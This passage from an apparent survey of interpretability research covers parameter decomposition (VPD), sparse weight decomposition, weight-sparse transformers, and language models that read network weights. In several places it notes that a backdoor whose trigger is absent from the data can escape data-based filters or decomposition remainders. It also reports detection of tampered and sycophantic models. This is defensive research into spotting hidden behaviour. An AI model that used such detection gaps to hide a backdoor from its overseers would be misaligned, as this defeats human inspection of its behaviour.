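Another problem is that these measurements require running the network, which reading the weights was meant to avoid. To compute effectiveness, Turner and colleagues ran the model on about 537 million tokens, more than five times the amount they had trained it on. Estimating helpfulness for a small sample of the weights took a billion tokens, and they say that neither measure scales well to the largest models. ERA and TWERA take less computation, but they also depend on the choice of text.

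A filter based on data removes any connection that the data do not use. If a token never occurs in the text, s is always zero, so every weight from that token has an effectiveness of zero, however large the weight is. If that token triggers a backdoor, the filter discards its connections along with the interference, although finding such behaviour was one of the main reasons for reading weights. Keeping every weight avoids this, but the reader then has to find the backdoor among 331 million connections, many of which are large only by accident.

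## 2025 to 2026: splitting weight matrices into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights, rather than a transcoder's, into a sum of simpler parts. It looks for a split where the network needs only a few parts on any one input, so a reader explaining a prediction can ignore the rest.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for such a sum:

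1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output the same.
4. Each part is simple.

### A matrix with two functions

Suppose a network multiplies its input by the matrix W = [[2, −1], [1, 2]]. On English text, the input to this matrix is always a multiple of (1, 0), and on computer code it is always a multiple of (1, 1). One way to split W is

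[[2, −1], [1, 2]] = [[2, −2], [1, −1]] + [[0, 1], [0, 3]]

| | Output for English, (1, 0) | Output for code, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| English part, [[2, −2], [1, −1]] | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Code part, [[0, 1], [0, 3]] | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Both together | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

The code part does nothing to English, so removing half or all of it makes no difference there. Both parts are also simple in that they have rank one, meaning each reads a single direction r and writes a single direction p. The matrix for such a part is prᵀ. The English part reads (1, −1) and writes (2, 1), and the code part reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 3).

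Singular value decomposition cannot find these parts, because the reading directions (1, −1) and (0, 1) are not perpendicular.

Splitting W into its two columns also gives rank-one parts, but processing code would then require both. If the inputs from code were multiples of (0, 1), the column split would be better, even though W is the same. The right parts therefore depend on the network's inputs as well as its weights.

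Without the third requirement, a decomposition could give every training example its own part, which would amount to a lookup table. Suppose somebody lists the English part twice, once for news and once for fiction, then the code part, and then the negative of the English part, which supposedly no input needs. These four parts still add up to W. On a news article, the news copy alone gives the right output, so removing the other three parts together leaves the output correct. But removing only the negative part leaves two copies of the English part, and the output becomes (4, 2) instead of (2, 1).

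The requirement also lets a reader combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the network's output on a news article and another explains its output on a program, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

### Attributions, then random removal

The earliest method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, dates from January 2025. Each of its parts contains a value for every weight in the network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, then runs the network again with only the k most important parts. It trains the parts to keep the output the same. The training objective also penalizes high-rank parts and any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.

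Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe three problems with attribution-based parameter decomposition. Every part takes as much memory as the whole network. The method finds the right parts in toy models only for a narrow range of settings, and the user has to choose k, the number of parts to use, without knowing how many an input needs. The method also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what would happen if somebody removed a part.

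Their own June 2025 method uses rank-one parts that each belong to a single matrix. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each part takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the parts can represent functions that overlap in superposition.

The method replaces the gradients with a direct test. A small trained network predicts the importance g of each part on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and runs the network. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while a part with an importance of 0 may end up anywhere between absent and intact. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three things:

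- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts
- the change in the network's output under random removal
- the sum of all the importances, each raised to a fixed power

The output term raises the importance of any part whose removal harms the output, and the last term lowers all importances, so there is no need to choose k. In the example, the best solution on English input is g = 1 for the English part and g = 0 for the code part.

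Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms and recovered the mechanisms in all of them, including two models that had been too difficult for the attribution-based method. In these models it was obvious which rank-one parts belonged together, but grouping them in a real network would require a further step.

### Searching for the most damaging removal

Random removal was too weak a test for language models. According to an appendix by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the later work, parts trained with random removal could look unimportant when tested the same way, even though some combination of removals made the predictions worse than random ones.

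This can happen when the parts' effects cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded parts affect a target's score, 50 of them by +0.1 and 50 by −0.1. Their total effect is zero whether all of them are present or all are removed. If each part is multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, most of the effects still cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.3. But removing only the 50 negative parts raises the score by 5, which multiplies the target's odds by almost 150.

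Goodfire's May 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for the most damaging combination of removals. It starts from one set, adjusts it step by step to increase the error, and trains the parts to keep the error low under the resulting removals. It also keeps the random removals.

VPD also adds a remainder to the parts of each matrix, so that together they always sum exactly to the matrix. The remainder counts as unneeded on every input, and a penalty keeps it small. Another penalty applies to parts that many inputs need, because a rank-one part can still have more than one function. If two functions write in the same direction p, their sum pr₁ᵀ + pr₂ᵀ equals p(r₁ + r₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. The penalty for one part that 2% of tokens need is slightly larger than the total for two parts that 1% of tokens need each, so training tends to keep the functions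 in separate parts. Braun and colleagues say they are not confident that this is the best way to measure simplicity.

The network that predicts the importances has also grown. It is now a transformer with eight layers, and the dimensions in Goodfire's appendix imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. A reader can read the parts without reading this network, but its predictions determine which parts the reader sees for a given input.

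### VPD on a small language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the vocabulary matrix. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. Only 9,972 of these are in use, and on average the model needs about 205 of those, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

Braun and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text when it uses the parts in different ways:

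| What the model uses | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Parts after random removal | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

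The last column shows each loss as a share of the original model's training. A value of 11.8% means the model predicts no better than the original did after 11.8% of its training. The percentages fall quickly because the loss changes slowly late in training, so even the rise from 2.71 to 2.72 corresponds to the last 17.6% of the computation.

The loss rises from 2.72 to 2.94 when the model uses only the parts with an importance above zero, so the supposedly unneeded parts have some combined effect. Random removal raises the loss less, presumably because it leaves half of each unneeded part in place on average.

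For comparison, Braun and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers about as much while replacing all the attention and MLP matrices at once, but GPT-4 is much larger than the model VPD was applied to, so the two figures are little evidence of which method is better.

The adversarial test went worse. The next table shows how far the predictions diverge from those of the original model when the search for damaging removals takes more steps:

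| Steps of the search | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search has found removals of supposedly unneeded parts that make the model diverge by far more.

Braun and colleagues reply that a decomposition should not have to survive every possible removal. Networks in superposition contain many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise. This noise normally cancels, as in the calculation with 100 parts, but an unrestricted search can always find removals that destroy the cancellation. Requiring complete robustness would therefore mean counting almost every circuit as important. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people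 are likely to make in practice. They expect that much more robustness is achievable, but say they do not know how much is enough.

The argument about noise is sound, and it explains why a long search might find failures even in a good decomposition, but it does not show that this decomposition's failures are harmless. A divergence of 1.35 after 40 steps is already large, and without a threshold the third requirement does not separate acceptable decompositions from bad ones.

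### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts or features. The loss rose less with VPD under all three ways of counting. However, VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, while transcoders are usually trained to imitate each layer separately, so the measure favoured VPD. VPD's advantage disappeared when both methods had the same objective, though it did perform better than transcoders on measures it had not been trained on.

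VPD's parts are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they discarded importances below 0.1, VPD's parts scored about as well as features from transcoders trained with the usual objective, and better than features from transcoders trained on the final predictions.

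VPD has a clearer advantage in attention layers, which ordinary transcoders leave alone. If a query part reads r_q and writes p_q, and a key part reads r_k and writes p_k, then together they add

(r_q · x)(p_q · p_k)(r_k · x′)

to the attention score between a token with state x and an earlier token with state x′. The middle factor depends only on the weights and, in this model, on the distance between the tokens. Each attention head has its own middle factor, so a single pair of parts can act in several heads. In the second layer, one such pair makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens. The model needs its query part on 96.7% of tokens and its key part on 99.8%. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part made little difference.

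Another pair connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", but often that "it" is in a previous sentence and is unrelated to the verb.

### How the model predicts "her"

For the text "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Most texts involve hundreds of parts, so Braun and colleagues trained new importances for this one target. They kept the parts fixed and required only that "her" stay likely under random and adversarial removal, which left 150 parts.

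They connected the parts in an attribution graph. The strength of a connection is the sensitivity of the later part's activation to the earlier part's, multiplied by the earlier part's activation and importance. They blocked the routes through other parts, so each connection shows only a direct effect. The two strongest connections to "her" belong to different routes:

- From "princess", the signal passes through two MLP parts in the first layer. The second of them responds to women's names and to texts about women, but also to some unrelated scientific text. Attention in the last layer then moves the signal from "princess" to "lost", where an output part raises the score of "her".
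- From "lost", it passes through first-layer parts that respond to verbs and then through two MLP parts in the third layer. The last of these is important when the model is about to predict a pronoun, among other things.

When the researchers removed the output part of the "princess" route from the original model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". This is good evidence that the part matters for the target, because they left the rest of the network intact.

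They also searched for a smaller graph without testing it against random or adversarial removal. It contained only six parts, which make up almost exactly the two routes above. The next table gives the probability of "her" with each graph:

| Graph | Other parts removed | Other parts removed at random | Other parts removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
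| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The first two columns show that the six parts are enough to produce "her", but these parts do not explain why the original model gives it 0.586 or what makes the alternatives less likely. All the values in those columns are well above that figure, so the missing parts must include some that favour other words. Braun and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are incomplete in the same way, because researchers usually found them without an adversarial test.

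The graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 parts, 95 of which are also in the first graph. Its own six-part version uses parts that are less specific to one sex. With only those six parts, the model predicted "his" for the sentence about the princess, which suggests that it predicts "his" by default and switches to "her" only when it has evidence of a woman.

The connection strengths in these graphs apply to only one text, like the local coefficients of a ReLU network. The graphs also cannot compute the prediction by themselves, because they summarize each nonlinear step between two parts as a single number. VPD identifies the weights that matter for a target, but it doesn't yet provide the function that connects them.

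### Editing the model's emoticons

If a part has a single function, changing it should change that function and little else. Braun and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six parts in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but not to the same character elsewhere. They then edited one of the six to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

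The edit keeps the part's reading direction r and replaces its writing direction p:

W′ = W − (p + αû)rᵀ

Here û is the unit vector that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The new writing direction is −αû, with a minus sign because this part's activation r · x is negative on emoticons. The two signs cancel, so the score of "o" rises.

The edit had the intended effect. The researchers compared its side effects with those of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They measured how much predictions changed on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on all other text. Compared with the manual edit, LoRA trained on ten examples had smaller side effects near the emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. LoRA trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects in both places. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes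 the side effects of the two approaches as similarly low, but notes a gap in performance.

Still, an edit written by hand came close to a trained one. VPD also supplied the training examples for LoRA, because the researchers used the part's importance to find the emoticons. But they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them. The edit also discards the part's old writing direction, so it mainly confirms what the part reads.

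### Do the parts belong to the network or to the objective?

Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one parts in infinitely many ways, and the decomposition's training objective picks one of them. The parts may therefore reflect the penalties that researchers chose more than anything in the network. Braun and colleagues partly concede this. They have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is, and they expect that better proxies exist than the ones they use.

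The researchers defend the approach by pointing out that every combination of parts is a set of weights that the original network could have had. A transcoder, by contrast, may compute things that the original layer could not. Results on toy models, where the researchers knew the right parts in advance, also support the approach.

Another experiment varied the number of parts available to VPD from half to four times the usual number. VPD used about the same number each time, and the quality of the predictions also stayed about the same. But transcoders used more features when more were available, splitting broad features into narrower ones. The number of parts VPD uses is therefore not just a result of how many the researchers allowed. However, all four runs used the same kind of objective, so they cannot show whether a different kind would have found the same parts.

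Backdoors can also go unnoticed with VPD, as they can with the filters that rank virtual weights by their effects on data. If the trigger never occurs in the training text, the backdoor's weights remain somewhere in the sum, possibly in the remainder, but a reader who looks only at the important parts would miss them. Similarly, if the model always uses two functions together, the data provide little basis for separating them.

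### Parts with few connections

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a different definition of simplicity. Their method, published in August 2026, also produces rank-one parts, but each part reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. It approximates W by a product AB of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. With the input h written as a row, it minimizes

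the average of |hW − hAB|² over a sample of inputs

while limiting the number of nonzero entries in A and B together. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so the method uses a procedure from model compression that improves A and B in turn.

In the example with English and code, the split into columns would be simpler by this criterion, even though code then needs both parts. The two columns have six connections in total, since each reads one input and writes two outputs, while the English and code parts have seven. Two reasonable definitions of simplicity can therefore lead to different splits of the same matrix.

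Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. Their method needed a few thousand tokens to reach a low error, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. They then looked for the parts responsible for four kinds of target, such as choosing the right pronoun. They ranked the parts by their estimated effect on the score of the right answer relative to wrong ones, kept the highest-ranked, and fixed the others at their average activations. At nearly equal loss, their parts needed far fewer connections to reproduce the behaviour than a transcoder or a modified version of VPD did. The result was similar for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B.

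The method minimizes something close to the number of connections, so this advantage is partly built in. Half of the connections also lead to positions in the residual stream. These positions have no individual meaning, so a part that writes to ten of them is not necessarily easier to understand than one that writes to all of them.

The comparison with VPD used a modified version because the original did not reach the required accuracy on a single matrix. This is weak evidence that VPD may not transfer easily to new settings, since it comes from the developers of a competing method and Goodfire designed VPD to decompose a whole model.

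Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulated, raising the loss to 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with equally few connections reached about the same loss using 140 times as much text. But the extra training made the parts match the original weights less closely than before, so they describe an altered copy of GPT-2.

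A variant of the method needs no data. It minimizes |W − AB|², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and AB, so it treats all input directions alike. With 75% fewer nonzero entries than the original matrix, this variant's error was 36.6% of the size of W, compared with 41.5% for the version that uses data. The version that uses data still predicted text better, because it uses its limited connections for inputs that actually occur.

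The variant without data could be more useful for finding backdoors, but an error of 36.6% leaves about 13% of the matrix's squared weights outside the parts, and a backdoor could be in that remainder. Yan and colleagues still use examples of the task to find the parts that matter for a target.

They also edited the model using the reading direction of one part, which raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216 for the prompt "The opposite of up is". This is a small effect, multiplying the odds of "down" against "left" by 1.24. The average divergence on seven unrelated prompts was only 0.00004, and the side effects were smaller than those of LoRA or an edit based on a random part when the intended effect was similar.

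Yan and colleagues warn that the parts they find can change with the objective, the sample of text, the starting values and the number of connections allowed, and they do not claim to have found the network's true parts. They also warn that the resulting explanations apply to a particular task and test procedure.

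## 2025 to 2026: networks with few weights, and language models that describe weights

Yan and colleagues approximated the matrices of a trained network with matrices that are mostly zeros. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers whose weights are mostly zeros, so a reader can work with the actual weights instead of an approximation. Each hidden unit in such a network has only a few connections, so training can't easily spread one concept over many units.

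### Training with most weights at zero

The OpenAI team trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, from all of the weights to as few as one in a thousand. The optimizer still computed updates for the weights at zero, so a weight could return if its update made it large enough to be kept.

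One part of the model stays dense (mostly nonzero). It is a table of how much each token adds to the score of each possible next token, like the direct path in Elhage and colleagues' analysis. With this table, the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that sparse models will ever match leading models. At a given width, setting more weights to zero makes the model easier to interpret but worse at predicting. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, but the team has found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

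### Finding the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, so the target is the difference between the two tokens' scores. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that can perform it. A node is a hidden unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one position of the residual stream.

Every node gets a switch, and the nodes still on after training form the circuit. Training adjusts the switches, but not the weights, to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes on as possible. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text. The usual goal was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token.

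These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model that predicts code equally well. When the team instead switched off only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell sharply.

### How the model closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections:

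1. In the first MLP layer, two hidden units read the embedding of the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first unit's output as its key and the second unit's output as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
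3. The head copies the value to the last token, where a positive number raises the score of the double mark and a negative number that of the single one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. The opening mark gets an attention score of 8 and the other tokens get 0, so its share of the attention is e⁸ / (e⁸ + 19), or about 0.99. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about 0.99 or −0.99, whatever the string contains.

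The two hidden units and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 may matter for other text. When Gao and colleagues looked at the whole training text, only some of the nodes kept exactly the meaning they have in this task.

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. A unit detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages its activation over the text so far. A high average indicates that one list is inside another, so the model predicts two brackets. If this account is right, the model should wrongly predict one bracket when a nested list is long, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The complete model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

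This is good evidence for the account, which correctly predicted an error on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. But the bracket circuit would have been hard to find from the weights alone. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

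To explain dense models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers called bridges that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on a different task, had a weaker effect, and the team calls both results preliminary.

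### Small circuits that the network does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of his three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. He objects that training thousands of switches to find a circuit may produce a combination that gives the right answers in a way the complete network never does. He cites earlier experiments in which a similar search of a network with random weights produced good results on images.

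Drori tested this with a nonsensical task. After "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "when", and after "when leo went to the woods," it had to predict "is". Nothing in the stories would teach a model to do this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes gave the required word a probability of around 95%. The sensible version, predicting "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.

Even the circuit for the sensible version works differently from the complete model. In the complete model, one attention head attends strongly to the name. The circuit has none of that head's query or key channels, so the head attends to all tokens equally. The circuit still produces the right pronoun because the only value channels left are active on names and almost nowhere else. In another circuit, a node that is positive on male names in the complete model is negative on female names after pruning.

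Drori's most damaging result is that many of the circuits he found follow a different rule from the one the complete model mostly uses. He searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names differ in gender, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A rule that matches the pronoun to the first name's gender fits all of these sentences, and so does a rule that picks the opposite of the second name's gender. If both names are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The complete model was right 81% of the time on sentences with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

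One cause is the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores. Switching off most nodes makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left, and a few weak contributions can decide the prediction. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. Holding it constant made the circuits behave more like the complete model in one network but less so in another, so this change does not solve the whole problem.

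Drori says his results are evidence against the search, not against sparse training. He set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. He thinks averages might have given circuits that were more faithful but used around 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". One commenter on the post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Another, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem there and recommended random or adversarial removal, as in VPD.

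The objection mostly does not apply to the bracket circuit, because the complete model made the error that the circuit predicted. The sixteenfold difference in size is less certain, because it is based on counting connections in whatever circuits the search finds. Drori suggests measuring it again with a search that also requires the circuits to be faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

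### Describing one weight across all text

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, asked whether a single short description can cover everything. Their procedure handles one weight at a time:

1. Set the weight to zero, and run the model with and without it on a large sample of text.
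2. Collect the places where the predictions changed most, enough to account for 90% of the total change.
3. Show these passages to a language model and ask it for a rule that says where the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function that looks at a token and at most eight tokens on either side. By default, the procedure collects 100 candidates and keeps the best.
4. Test the rule on new text.

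The test compares four losses. L_all is the loss of the complete model and L_none the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_rule is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies, and L_rest the loss when it is present only where the rule does not apply. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_all) / (L_none − L_all)

inverse = 1 − (L_rest − L_all) / (L_none − L_all)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

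Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight present only where the rule applies, the loss is still 0.0001 above its original value, so recovery is 0.9. With the weight present only elsewhere, the loss is 0.0008 above its original value, so inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75, so this one does.

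Uninformative rules can score highly. A rule that applies to every token puts the weight back everywhere, so recovery is 1, inverse is 0 and the score is a perfect 1. A rule that applies to a random 90% of tokens scores about 0.9. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any rule that applies to more than half of the tokens, which limits random rules to a score of about 0.5.

Some rules are very simple. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters on the Python keywords "import" and "from", and this rule has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. A weight in the string circuit needs a rule that uses earlier tokens, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83.

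Recovery can also exceed 1. A weight in Drori's sparse model that matters on the word "as" has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. The model therefore predicts better when this weight acts only on "as" than when it acts everywhere, because on the rest of the text the weight slightly worsens its predictions, as an interference weight would.

### How many weights pass

The strictest test requires a weight's score on new text to reach the threshold and to be reliably above the level of an uninterpretable weight, so that a lucky sample is not enough:

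| Model | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

The abstract of one version of the paper gives a higher figure for the sparse models, 12 to 31%, which appears to be the share of weights that passed a single check on new text, before the reliability requirement. The conference version's abstract gives 17 to 35% for the sparse models and 5 to 9% for the dense ones. The reliability requirement matters most for dense models, where many scores lie near the 0.5 that a random rule can reach and some pass by chance. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the weights again on ten separate samples of text, 85 to 90% of the variation between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia.

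The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching between four models changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the networks stayed the same. The advantage of sparse models is therefore better established than any particular percentage. Some weights may also fail only because a short Python function cannot express their role. For instance, such a function cannot determine whether a phrase refers to a person.

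A rule for when a weight matters is not enough to determine what the weight computes. For example, the rule about "import" and "from" doesn't show which next tokens the weight makes more likely. The rule also doesn't explain any one target, because the test measures the loss over all text. Combining the rules with the signs of the weights reveals more about what a unit computes. One hidden unit in Drori's sparse model is active on verbs of speech. Among its strongest incoming weights, six positive ones matter on words such as "said" and "whispered", and three negative ones matter on words such as "thought" and "believed". The unit's activations show that it responds to speech, and the negative weights show that it also actively excludes verbs of thinking.

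### Language models as readers of weights

In that procedure, the language model receives only text, not the weight. Kabra and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict the outputs of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights. They gave it the weights directly, with each row of a weight matrix as a token. Every training step used different transformers, so the language model could not memorize them and had to learn to multiply.

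When the language model had to find the largest entry in the product of a matrix and a vector, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%, for some 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. But it could not compute a whole MLP block in one pass, and its accuracy on that task stuck at 45%. It had apparently learned to ignore the MLP's weights and look only at the input. An MLP block adds its result to its input, so a classifier that looks only at the input gets 45.1%.

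Accuracy reached 99% on new transformers only when Kabra and colleagues divided the calculation into five passes, each of which multiplied by one matrix. Ordinary code applied the nonlinearities and combined the results. Combining the steps is the hard part of reading a hidden layer, and the code could have done the multiplications too, so the result shows that a language model can take in weights accurately, but not that it can explain them. A separate version, trained to answer questions about unusual weights, flagged 94% of the models tampered with in one specific way, but also 20% of the clean ones.

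In November 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, could read weights printed as text without any such training (summarized in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, 2026). Given only the middle layers of three small language models, Astra named the language of each one's training text and identified exactly which attention heads copy. In four attempts, it could not tell from the weights of two larger models which one was sycophantic. It succeeded when it was also given the models' attention patterns on prompts it had written, which requires running the models. Even among simple networks, larger ones seem harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

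### Reading or remembering

A language model can answer correctly about a network from its memory of similar networks rather than from the network's weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five datasets and gave Claude every weight as text, but no tools and no dataset or class names.

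Claude's local arithmetic was good. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. A step called batch normalization stores a running estimate of the variance, which starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each update. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains, and the stored numbers were close to that.

Claude also recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs in ten classes, and in two cases it named all ten classes correctly. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one such network, which moved the four vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude noticed that these four belong together, but it still named the outputs in the standard order, mislabeling automobile and truck as deer and horse. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

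Less familiar datasets led to similar mistakes. Claude mistook three networks trained on fast-food photographs for CIFAR-10 networks. It also said, with 70% confidence, that another network classifies animal photographs, when that network classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly found that a feature for green supports this network's output 4, but it called the output "frog" when the class is trees.

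This test is harder than explaining a prediction in one respect: weights do not contain the names of the classes, whereas somebody who wants to explain a target usually knows what it stands for. The hidden layers matter more for explaining a prediction, but Claude said it studied only the first and last layers closely and sampled the ones between. For a network that tells cats from dogs, it used 10 of the 78 units in the last hidden layer and concluded that the evidence for one class was strongest at the top of the image, which it interpreted as heads and ears. When Ahmed repeated the calculation with all 78 units, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows.

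Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and he points out that following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. He does not claim to refute the results with Astra. He proposes giving the language model a specific input and asking for the network's exact outputs, a question it could not answer from memory. He also proposes repeating the experiments with Python available, to find out whether arithmetic is the only obstacle.
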